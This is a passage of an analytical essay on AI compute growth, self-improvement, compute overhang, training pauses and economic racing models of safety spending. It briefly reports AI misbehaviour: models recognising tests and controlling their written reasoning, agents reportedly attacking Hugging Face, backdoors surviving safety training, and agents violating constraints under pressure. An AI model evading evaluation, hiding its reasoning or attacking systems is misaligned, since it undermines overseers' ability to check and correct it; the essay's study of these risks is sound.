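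A rough calculation shows that this could be right. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's total compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. With the two values of α above and no floor, cutting the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 takes between 3 and 30 times as much effective compute. At the low end, bringing the backlog of chips into use would more than explain the fall. At the high end, better algorithms would also be needed. The exponents come from other models and other text, so this range can't establish whether the chips explain the fall, but it does show that the record doesn't prove AI is speeding up its own development.

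Measurement error could also affect the curve. The sample of code is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. The blogger thezvi mentions both problems in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but doubts that they produced the pattern. The change in tokens came in 2024, so it can hardly explain a break in 2026.

### Could AI improve itself without more chips?

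Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a fully automated version in which the pace depends on how much compute the systems have and how quickly they find ways to use it more efficiently. If compute is a hard limit, whoever controls the chips can also control the speed of self-improvement. That control is much weaker if AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by finding more efficient methods.

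Economists have a standard way to describe this, a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on the two inputs it is:

Y = (½ R^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output, R is research labour (human or AI) and C is now the compute available for research. All three start at 1. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other, for example how many experiments careful thought can replace. When σ is low, nearly every idea needs an experiment, and extra thinking soon stops helping.

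| Change in inputs | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the labour, same compute | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| A thousand times the labour, same compute | 2.0 | 266 |
| Same labour, three times the compute | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Ten times the labour, three times the compute | 4.6 | 6.0 |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 0.5, adding AI researchers can at most double output while compute stays fixed. Extra compute also becomes more valuable once AI supplies plenty of labour. Tripling compute multiplies output by 1.5 when labour is scarce, but by about 2.5 (from 1.8 to 4.6) when labour is ten times as abundant. A large compute programme would then speed up progress far more after research is automated than before. At an elasticity of 2, it would speed up progress less after automation than before.

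Nobody knows the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The paper's baseline model gives about 2.6. A second model, which accounts for experiments on the largest AI models needing more compute as those models grow, gives a value close to zero. If labour and compute are weighted equally, ten times the labour with the same compute would multiply research output more than fourfold in the first case and add almost nothing in the second. The data come from a period when AI did little research, so both estimates may be a poor guide to a company with a million AIs doing research.

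Davidson considers the need for slow, expensive experiments the strongest reason to doubt that AI progress could be very fast, but not a decisive one. Abundant AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear and learn more from the results. OpenAI's researchers seem to think that agents can make up for some lost compute. In a survey reported in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the median respondent would give up 30% of the team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months. That is a modest trade, though, and it doesn't show that a thousand times as many agents could manage without new chips.

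Even if compute isn't the limit, good ideas may get harder to find. Davidson imagines an AI researcher that takes three months to write three papers, which together allow two such researchers to run on the same chips. If the next doubling takes four papers, the pair finish in two months and progress accelerates. If it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows. Progress on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, was only just on the accelerating side, but the data were noisy and image recognition may be a poor guide to research on advanced AI.

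### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic, using confidential research, interviews and results from unreleased models. According to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a range of about 1.3 to 3 times from the METR report. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) gives an estimate that AI's growing role in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration.

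METR is convinced that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause of faster AI progress. Chips can still play a large role, because AI agents need them to run, and companies can now run agents as research assistants on compute that would once have gone into a bigger training run. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and the heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000 worth.

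The 80% figure is much less certain than the doubling. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread, notes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents then. Anthropic's doubling came only in late 2025 and may be the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. If so, Anthropic's pace should now stay roughly constant, whereas a feedback loop would make it rise again.

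Measures of AI's help with research don't resolve this. METR (2026) warned in July that employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them (around fourfold at Anthropic) should be treated with great caution, and that it is hard to infer research speed from an eightfold rise in lines of code. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would have been the best evidence on whether compute is the limit. METR's report is strong evidence that Anthropic sped up, but much weaker evidence that it will keep accelerating.

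### What slower compute growth would do

Compute at the top developers can't keep quadrupling for long. Epoch AI calculates that once these developers use most of the world's chips, keeping up that pace would require world spending on AI hardware and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop when this growth slows, since chips would still improve and the stock of them would keep growing even if spending stayed flat.

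A compute slowdown could still delay AI progress by years. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker model the length of task that AI can complete. In their model, compute also drives algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute eventually slows algorithmic progress too. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, they find that AI would reliably complete month-long tasks seven years later than the simple trend suggests. But the model assumes that AI can't speed up its own research while compute stays fixed. That assumption may already be failing if METR is right about Anthropic.

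The effect of a single site depends on whose progress is being measured. A new campus the size of Abilene would add about 5% to the world's running compute as of March 2026. Since the world's compute is tripling every year, the campus would bring its growth forward by about 16 days. The same campus would have added 60% to OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, equal to about four months of growth at the company's recent pace. A country that refuses such a site therefore barely slows worldwide progress, but it might noticeably slow one company's.

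### Less time for safety work, or better safety work?

Some safety work takes months however many chips are available. Testers have to design new exercises, companies have to see how customers misuse a model, and governments have to write rules. If the time between new models halves, so does the time for this work. Davidson worries that progress could accelerate just as dangerous abilities emerge and existing safety methods stop working. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, a single year could bring a jump comparable to going from GPT-2, arguably the first model to reliably write coherent paragraphs, almost to GPT-4.

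Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, shares part of this worry. He expects AI to help with safety research, but probably not fast enough to keep up if pretraining accelerates as much as it could. Although OpenAI has commercial reasons to say the opposite, he also expects today's methods of checking models to get worse as loss falls, because models will more often recognise that they are being tested.

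The reply is that researchers learn more from stronger models. In 2022, nobody could have studied how hundreds of AI agents cooperate to attack a company, because no model could do it. Experiments on weak models might also have missed two subtler problems. Kaplan acknowledges that stronger models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning contains when told to.

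Stronger models may also behave better. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better, the small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the much stronger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. But as Kaplan concedes, a model may behave well because it realises it is being tested, so the trend is hard to interpret.

Advanced models can do some of the safety research too. Anthropic had a group of AI agents work on the open problem of how to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in compute, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. However, the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Much safety work can't be scored automatically, so people still have to judge whether a result is convincing.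 If AI does 80% of a project ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole project is only about 3.6 times as fast.

The reply is partly right, but it mostly supports having a strong model to study and gives little reason to hurry on to the next one. A team will learn more about a model in a year than in three months. Extra compute helps safety if researchers use it to run more experiments on existing models, but hurts if the developer uses it to replace those models before anyone understands them, which commercial pressure encourages.

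Kaplan proposes, among other measures, that a developer should wait for a period before letting a new model help build its successor. During that time, researchers could use the chips to test the model.

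## Whether building early prevents sudden jumps later

Some people who take AI risk seriously have argued for building advanced AI quickly. They worry about compute overhang, meaning existing compute that nobody yet uses for frontier AI. If a large stock of chips builds up, a developer who starts using it could make AI much more capable almost overnight. If developers instead use each generation of chips as it arrives, there is never enough unused compute to cause a jump.

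### Altman's argument

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the best-known version of this argument in OpenAI's February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The essay defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems generally smarter than humans. Altman thought AGI that came soon would probably bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang", where "takeoff" is the period in which the first such systems give way to far more powerful ones. The journalist Garrison Lovely later quoted this to criticise him in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*.

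The reasoning is that chips get better and cheaper every year, whether or not anyone knows how to build AGI with them. If AGI comes late, its developers will have plenty of affordable chips and can scale up at once. If it comes early, the first systems will already need a large share of the world's chips, and developers will have to wait for factories to make more before each further step. During that wait, researchers can experiment to find out how to make the systems safe, and everyone else can adapt.

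Few people in the debate dispute that a gradual takeoff would be easier to manage than a sudden one. The weak point in the case for building early is its unstated assumption that AI companies don't affect how fast the supply of chips grows. That assumption was more plausible when Nvidia designed its graphics chips mainly for video games.

### Spare chips and better algorithms

People use "overhang" to mean two things. One is a stock of chips that nobody has yet used for AI, or at least for frontier AI. The other is the room left to improve algorithms on chips that AI companies already use.

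The room for AI to become more efficient could be enormous. If Anyone Builds It's page *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* points out that a human runs on roughly the power of a large light bulb, while a modern data centre draws as much as a small city. (The site accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want the world to stop building superintelligent AI.) An AI that needed a large share of the world's compute might discover methods that let the same chips run a thousand smarter-than-human AIs.

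Altman's argument that building early prevents sudden jumps later holds only for jumps caused by spare chips. A developer can use up spare chips by training on them, but training a bigger model doesn't exhaust the possible improvements to algorithms. Early research finds some of the easier improvements one at a time, which helps a little, but nobody knows how many are left. A larger stock of chips also makes any later discovery more dangerous. If a new method cuts the compute needed to run an AI by 90%, a world with 60 million H100-equivalents can run three times as many copies as a world with 20 million.

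Even chips being used to train a frontier model become available when training ends. The developer can then run many copies of the model on them, as in Davidson's toy calculation of 40,000 tireless researchers.

### Lovely's objection

Less than a year after Altman's essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion for making more AI chips. Lovely replied that this would recreate the overhang Altman had warned about. More chips would bring AGI sooner and let it scale up faster once it arrived, without anyone necessarily understanding it better.

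Lovely doubted that Altman would raise the $7 trillion, but Stargate is a very large expansion. Yudkowsky and Soares's site calls Altman's argument an excuse and says his rush to build more hardware showed it was hollow. That criticism of Altman may be fair, but an insincere argument can still be correct. There are also some serious replies to Lovely.

Chips already in use can still enable a sudden jump, because a data centre used to answer customers' questions today can train a frontier model next month. This weakens the argument that building early is safer because AI companies put new chips to work immediately and developers discover problems as they scale up. That argument treats a stockpile of chips on which nobody has tried advanced AI as the dangerous case.

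The spare capacity in this sense is already large. At a fifth of its peak speed, the finished Abilene site could do 10^26 operations in about three days, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer operations than that to train. A much longer training run is physically possible, though companies have other uses for their chips and such a run might be a poor use of them.

Another reply is that AI chips are specialised, so a radically new kind of AI might run badly on them. That would limit a jump from a new design, but not one from a better version of today's models.

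A defender of Altman could also say that his factories would add little to the overhang because someone else would build the chips anyway. But if rivals will use the chips anyway, his hurry to build AGI also does little to reduce the overhang, and the safety case for hurrying disappears.

### When spending reaches its ceiling

The argument also depends on when powerful AI arrives. *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance* (Gloor, 2023) distinguishes two periods. During the ramp-up, training runs grow because chips improve and developers spend more. Once developers spend as much as they ever would on a run, growth is much slower because it comes almost entirely from cheaper computation.

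Early development can make the later takeoff more gradual only if transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society) arrives after spending has reached its ceiling, when a developer can't respond to a breakthrough by spending ten times as much. If transformative AI arrives while spending is still rising, developers can still scale up a lot, so earlier progress mostly makes the danger arrive sooner.

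AI investment is still rising in 2026 and is now almost 1% of world output. If it grew by 70% a year, like the largest cloud companies' spending, it would reach 5% in about three years. Spending may therefore reach its ceiling soon, but if transformative AI arrives before about 2029, it would probably arrive while spending is still rising, when Altman's argument doesn't apply.

Gloor takes seriously one case for building early. If someone had spent billions of dollars to train GPT-3 many years early, safety researchers would have had a useful model to study for much longer, and the next step would have been too expensive to take quickly. We might well prefer that world to ours. But nobody can recreate that situation now, and Gloor adds that slowing down too early might still be fine, while slowing down too late is irreversible.

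### A two-year halt

Overhang is also a common argument against pausing AI. It raises the question of how big the jump would be if governments banned large training runs for two years and then lifted the ban in a single day.

Suppose better algorithms triple the effect of a given amount of compute each year. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a similar estimate in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), where the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. Suppose also that the stock of chips triples each year, as it did in 2025, and that developers use the same share of it for a training run after the ban as they did before. Without a ban, the largest runs would have grown fourfold a year.

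| Case | Growth in compute per run | Growth from algorithms | Effective compute after two years | How it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 16 times | 9 times | 144 times | Gradually |
| Training halts, building continues | 9 times | 9 times | 81 times | In one step |
| Training and building both halt | None | 9 times | 9 times | In one step |

With no halt, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, so an 81-fold jump equals about 21 months of ordinary progress. If building continues during a two-year halt, the halt delays AI by only about three months. Safety researchers get 24 months with today's models instead of 21 months with steadily stronger ones, and they are worse off if they learn even slightly more from the stronger models. Lawmakers gain three months before they have to deal with the jump.

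If chip building stops too, the jump equals only about 11 months of ordinary progress, and the net delay is more than a year. Altman was right that waiting can cause a jump, but the example suggests that the better response is to build fewer chips in the meantime rather than to build AGI sooner.

These numbers are rough. The estimate for algorithms has a 95% range of 5 to 14 months per halving, so the jump could be anywhere from 30-fold to 250-fold if building continues, and from 3-fold to 28-fold if it stops. The jump also depends on the share of chips given to the run. A developer that gave its first run after the ban nearly twice its old share would reach the full 144-fold jump.

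Some estimates are much larger, but they are questionable. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Against argument from overhang risk* calculated that training runs could be 32,000 times larger after a three-year pause, assuming 64 times as much compute per dollar, a 64-fold gain from algorithms and eight times the spending. Epoch AI's estimate of 30% more performance per dollar each year would make the hardware factor about 2.2 and the total about 1,100.

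### What would soften the jump

The worst case requires a total ban that ends suddenly. If regulators instead limited the size of training runs, developers could keep training models of the permitted size with better algorithms. The ninefold gain from algorithms would then arrive gradually, leaving a ninefold jump from chips when the limit ended. If the limit also doubled each year, that jump would be only a little over twofold.

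In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof prefers limits of this kind, which rise over time and which officials can adjust. On this view, a short early pause mostly wastes time, because the most valuable months for preparation come just before AI reaches dangerous abilities, and a slowdown should cover those months. But even a constant limit on operations lets effective compute triple each year, so regulators would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to hold capability steady.

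Catching up may also be harder than the arithmetic implies. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* concludes that a developer's progress after a pause would fall somewhere between returning to the old trend and merely resuming at the old rate. Developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one, and new models bring in revenue and help with research. A company that trains no new models loses some of these benefits, but I assume no such losses in the table.

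*Against argument from overhang risk* adds that a pause would reduce demand for chips, research and new staff, so every input would grow more slowly. It also argues that an overhang leaves safety researchers with less time only if developers can use it up within months, or perhaps a year.

There is little historical evidence that technologies catch up dramatically after a pause. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs for cases where outside events stopped a technology's progress, its main input kept improving, and the technology then quickly returned to its old trend. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted record attempts while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. When jet-powered cars appeared in 1963, the record rose very quickly for two years, though it didn't quite return to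 the trend.

AI Impacts offers some reasons why good examples are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and talented people leave a field they think is finished, and the input improves more slowly when a major customer stops buying. The last reason is weaker for a ban that covers only training, because companies would still need chips to run finished models.

OpenAI may be the best example so far of the compute overhang its chief executive had warned about, if gw is right that a two-year backlog of compute helped make its loss fall so fast in 2026. No government imposed the delay, however, and the chips were in use in the meantime.

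### Slowing down while building continues

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower capability gains so that safety work could keep up. Altman agreed, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Neither wants to stop training altogether. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, and Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has already delayed some training.

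Amodei's reasons resemble the stronger part of Altman's earlier argument. La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026) reports that in 2023 he saw little point in slowing down because models were too limited for anyone to study problems such as deception properly. Extra time is more useful now that models are more capable.

Construction is continuing, however, and Invesco's *Are we slowing down AI progress?* predicts that demand for compute will keep growing even if frontier development slows, because existing models will get cheaper and more people will use them. Under these conditions, pacing is closest to the middle row of the table, but milder because training continues. Each year of pacing would widen the gap between the models developers release and the models they could train if they stopped holding back.

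That gap makes an agreement harder to keep. As felipecalerof notes, a larger overhang increases the reward for breaking the limit and puts the forbidden level of capability within reach of more companies and countries. Carlsmith calculates that if the leader paused, better algorithms alone would let a rival with 10% of its compute catch up in a little over two years, and a rival with 1% in about four and a half years. If the rival with 10% also tripled its stock of chips every year, it would catch up in about a year.

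Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, lists overhangs among the ways restraint could backfire. He worries more that restraint could concentrate power or give up ground to authoritarian states. In the version he prefers, developers would have to meet a safety standard before each new stage, and limits on compute would tighten as algorithms improved. He thinks a large coalition of countries could make this work for at least a few years. He rejects the picture of a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. Under his system, developers would need permission for each step, so an overhang could grow without causing a jump, provided the system didn't collapse.

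Slowing construction as well would make a collapse less dangerous, but it would affect far more than frontier AI. felipecalerof opposes a moratorium on data centres because it would also hold back useful, less risky systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He recommends instead limiting and taxing the compute that AI companies use for research and development. That would spare hospitals and small businesses, but the chips serving them could still be used for frontier training if the limit failed.

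## When cheaper compute makes competitors less careful

AI developers use compute for safety as well as capability. Testing a model, monitoring its agents and studying how it works all use chips that could otherwise train a stronger model. Cheaper compute lets a developer do more safety work and more training, so it isn't obvious whether its models become safer or more dangerous. The outcome depends largely on competitors, who can buy the same cheap chips and may pull ahead of any developer that spends too much on safety.

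Economists study this problem with racing models, simple mathematical games in which each player wants to finish first and a disaster hurts everyone. These models can show which facts determine whether a policy such as a chip subsidy makes a disaster more likely, but they can't estimate how likely a disaster is.

### Why racers cut corners

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. The enmity e is how much teams mind losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

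Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster with n teams is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. If μ and the enmity e are both 1, the chance is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to zero and 60%.

Information about rivals can increase the risk. If the two teams in this example know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

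This model does not include compute. Each team's capability is random, and the only disadvantage of safety is that it makes a team fall behind. Studying the effect of cheaper chips requires a model in which teams buy them.

### A race with a price for compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built one. Each player buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s). Two production functions turn compute into results:

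p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is the performance of the player's AI and s is its safety, expressed as odds. The player avoids causing a disaster with probability s/(1 + s), so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the player is at safety and performance, respectively. If compute for performance rises by 1%, performance rises by about β%. The exponent α plays the same role for safety and is unrelated to the α in the formula for pretraining loss.

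The parameter θ measures the safety-performance trade-off, or how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the player spends more on safety. If θ is 0, performance does not affect the odds of safety. θ can be negative if safety and performance rise together, as they might for self-driving cars, since few people would buy a capable but unsafe car.

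The power law for performance has good support from research on scaling. For safety, Jensen and colleagues could cite only a few benchmarks.

Players compete for a prize worth 1. Player i wins with probability

q_i = p_i / (p_1 + … + p_n)

so a player with twice the performance of its only rival wins two-thirds of the time. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each player also pays a cost d. If S is the chance of no disaster, then in the main version of the model player i tries to maximise

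u_i = S × q_i − (1 − S) × d_i − r × (X_s,i + X_p,i)

In this version, any player can cause a disaster independently of the others, and S is the product of the players' values of s/(1 + s), so two players who are each 90% safe have an 81% chance of avoiding disaster. In the alternative version, only the winner can cause a disaster, and S is the average of those values, weighted by each player's chance of winning. The same two players would have a 90% chance of avoiding disaster.

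Both versions are plausible. The first fits what happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face with a prototype that hadn't won any race. The second fits a danger that only the world's most advanced system could pose.

The equations have no simple general solution, so Jensen and colleagues solved them by computer. Their program finds each player's best response to the others' last choices and repeats this until no player would do better by changing.

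### When cheaper compute lowers safety

For identical players, cheaper compute lowers safety exactly when θ is greater than α/β. This holds for both versions of disaster risk.

To see why, substitute the first production function into the second:

s = A × B^(−θ) × X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ)

If a player increases both kinds of compute by a factor of c, its odds of safety change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). The extra safety compute multiplies the odds by c^α, while the extra performance it has to keep safe divides them by c^(θβ). The odds fall when θ is greater than α/β.

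Suppose α and β are both 0.5, which makes the threshold value of θ equal to 1, and two players are each 90% safe. Both then double all their spending on compute without changing how they divide it. If θ is 0.5, each player's odds of being safe rise from 9 to 10.7, and the joint chance of no disaster rises from 81% to about 84%. If θ is 2, the odds fall to 6.4 and the joint chance falls to about 75%.

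This example shows returns to scale but isn't a solved equilibrium, because real players would also change how they divide their compute. The table adds an equilibrium for each value of θ, calculated from the equations above, assuming that the price of compute halves and that players lose only the prize in a disaster (d = 0).

| θ | No disaster, if both double all spending | No disaster, if the price halves and both re-plan | Share of compute for safety, if they re-plan |
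|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81% to 84% | 81% to 83% | 18% to 16% |
| 1 | 81% to 81% | 81% to 81% | 20% to 20% |
| 2 | 81% to 75% | 81% to 78% | 25% to 30% |

Re-planning softens the effect of cheap compute but doesn't reverse it. At θ = 2, each player more than doubles its safety compute and raises safety's share of the total, but disaster still becomes more likely because the systems are harder to make safe. At θ = 0.5, safety's share falls, but the players are still safer. The share of compute a company spends on safety is therefore a poor guide to whether its safety work is keeping up.

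The price of a given amount of compute will keep falling whether or not governments subsidise chips. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, it halves in a little over two and a half years. A compute programme that lowers chip prices makes some of that fall happen sooner.

### How strong is the trade-off?

Nobody has measured θ for a frontier model. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) provides the closest evidence, measuring how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target grows with model size. If a model twice as large needs twice the effort, the exponent for this growth is 1. The corresponding exponent in the racing model is θβ/α, as long as performance compute grows in proportion to model size. An exponent above 1 would then mean that cheaper compute lowers safety.

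Canale's estimates of the exponent are all below 1. The compute needed to bring the success rate of attacks on a set of text classifiers below 10% grew with an exponent of 0.60. For Qwen2.5 chatbot models with up to 72 billion weights, the exponent was about zero for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky attitudes the models expressed. It was 0.89 for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but it isn't clear from the data whether the true value is below 1. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so compute grows faster than model size and the real threshold is probably higher than 1, which makes these results more reassuring.

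These results are still a weak basis for confidence about frontier models. The models tested were small by current standards, and most of the tests asked them to choose between two answers. Among the larger models, the exponents for false answers and risky attitudes rose towards 1. Canale also shows mathematically that if several problems grow at different rates, data from small models will understate how fast the total grows later, when the fastest-growing problem makes up most of it.

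More compute doesn't help developers much with problems they don't know about. One of the tests concerned a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on. Trainers who knew the trigger removed the backdoor with at most 256 examples, but when they didn't know it, the backdoor remained after safety training at four of the five model sizes.

Other studies compare finished models of different sizes, with mixed results. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) finds no general link between size and safety. Larger Gemma models were safer than smaller ones, but larger Llama and Qwen models were less safe. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested AI agents under pressure to meet a performance target. In 12.5% of cases, the smaller gpt-oss model behaved safely and the larger one didn't. In 16.2% of cases, the larger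 Qwen3.6 model behaved safely and the smaller one didn't, while the reverse happened in 1.2%.

Training methods may explain some of the disagreement. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), larger models were much less safe than smaller ones from the same family when trained with a standard method, but about equally safe when training examples were introduced in stages. The largest had only 8 billion weights, and the result comes from a single training run at each size. *aiXamine* (2026) similarly finds that safety training matters more than size. If that is right, θ isn't fixed, and better safety methods could bring it below the threshold.

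θ describes what happens when safety spending stays the same, so comparing finished models doesn't measure it directly. The UK government reported in December 2025 that its testers needed several hours to find a general way around one model's safeguards, up from minutes for the previous generation. That is a roughly 40-fold improvement, although the testers could still get past every system. Safety and performance can therefore rise together, but the developer may have spent much more on safeguards for the newer model, so θ could still be high.

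For ordinary misbehaviour such as false answers, θ seems likely to be below the threshold, but for loss of control it could easily be above it. Pachocki warns that safety tests get less reliable as models improve. If he is right, developers would need more effort just to learn whether a model is safe, which is a reason to expect a high θ for loss of control.

### Subsidies for one player

A government can also subsidise compute for only one player. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy of this kind can make disaster as unlikely as the government likes, provided that a disaster does some harm beyond the loss of the prize. The subsidised player gets so far ahead that its rivals are practically unable to compete, so it no longer has to worry about performance and can spend its cheap compute on safety.

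Smaller subsidies can have the opposite effect. Unless θ is low, safety falls at first as one player's compute gets cheaper, and recovers only when the price is very low. A government that starts such a programme and stops halfway could make the world less safe than if it had done nothing.

The effect also depends on who gets the subsidy. Jensen and colleagues model two players, one of them twice as productive at performance, and halve the price for one or both. When any player can cause a disaster and θ is low, helping the stronger player is worse than helping the weaker one, because a wider gap forces the weaker player to be less careful. When θ is higher, helping the stronger player is better, because both players are reluctant to spend much on safety and a bigger lead reduces some of the pressure on the one most likely to win. At the highest values of θ they tried, giving no subsidy was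 safest.

In the model, government help for the more careful company works reliably only in extreme cases. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one company wrongly believes that safety is very easy to achieve, the government should help the other company. If the two companies' beliefs are fairly close, helping the more careful one may backfire.

The advice can reverse when the careful player expects more harm from a disaster than its rival does, and helping the reckless player can then be safer. Helping the careful player pushes its rival to reduce safety to keep up, and the careful player may not be able to make up for the extra danger. If the reckless player gets the help instead, it is under less pressure, and the careful player still refuses to give up much safety. Both players in the model want to win the prize, though, and a developer that cared only about safety would behave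 differently.

Some evidence suggests that real people react to competition this way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a racing game in pairs. A safe move took a player one step forward. An unsafe move took them one and a half steps and paid more, but increased their own risk of a setback at the end. Players were more likely to choose an unsafe move right after their opponent made one, and those who were behind made more unsafe moves than those who were ahead.

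The experiment was designed to test something else, and both of its main hypotheses failed. Neither raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% nor players' general attitude to risk made a significant difference to how often they played unsafely. The opponent's last move had a strong effect, but the effect of being behind was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a company would calmly accept defeat when the government subsidises its rival.

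### What the price model leaves out

Jensen and colleagues checked most of their claims by solving the model at a finite number of sample points, and they acknowledge that there could be exceptions. The condition for identical players has stronger support because it also follows from the equations when there are two players who are each at least two-thirds safe to begin with.

In the model, the prize has a fixed value, regardless of how capable the winning AI is or how soon it arrives. In reality, a more capable AI earns more money, and one that arrives earlier starts earning sooner. A company with no serious rivals left would therefore still have a reason to hurry, so a huge subsidy might improve safety far less than it does in the model.

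The model also assumes that players can't enter or leave the race, but cheaper compute could attract new competitors, which would probably raise the risk. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race through the period when AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab has its own compute and decides how much of it to use for capability research. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. It rises because each lab has more rivals to beat and takes less account of the danger it creates for the others.

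Only the direction of that result deserves much weight, because Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and fitted the model to it. Competition still matters if the starting risk is 25%, since a common limit on how much compute labs use for capability research cuts the risk to about 4%. But the difference in risk between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

New competitors may not arrive as fast as this suggests. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that an advantage for the first company to release a product can cause a race to the bottom, but that companies may also wait to learn from their rivals' experience. Waiting is more attractive when companies lose little by being second.

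In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe changes direction at a critical number of firms. Below that number, each firm expects to gain from reaching AGI, and extra resources can make the outcome safer. Above it, firms expect AGI to do them more harm than good, but they race anyway because they would suffer from a rival's catastrophe even if they dropped out.

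This gives a different answer from the price model, where the effect of cheaper compute depends on θ and identical players react the same way however many rivals they face. The two ideas are compatible in principle, but nobody knows θ or the critical number of firms for the real industry.

Finally, players in the price model make a single choice and can't respond to each other. Real developers compete repeatedly, every few months, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that this repetition could help. In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. If they get ahead of safety, they risk a disaster that ends both firms' profits. They race when the danger is low, while only slowing down is stable when it is high. In between, either outcome can last, depending heavily on what each firm expects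 the other to do.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier in this model. Compute that speeds up capability but not safety would probably make it harder. Secrecy also makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress has time to build a lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong et al. found the opposite about secrecy, but the teams in their model choose only once. When firms can respond to each other, each has a reason to slow down if it sees its rival do so.

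### Backing one company or many

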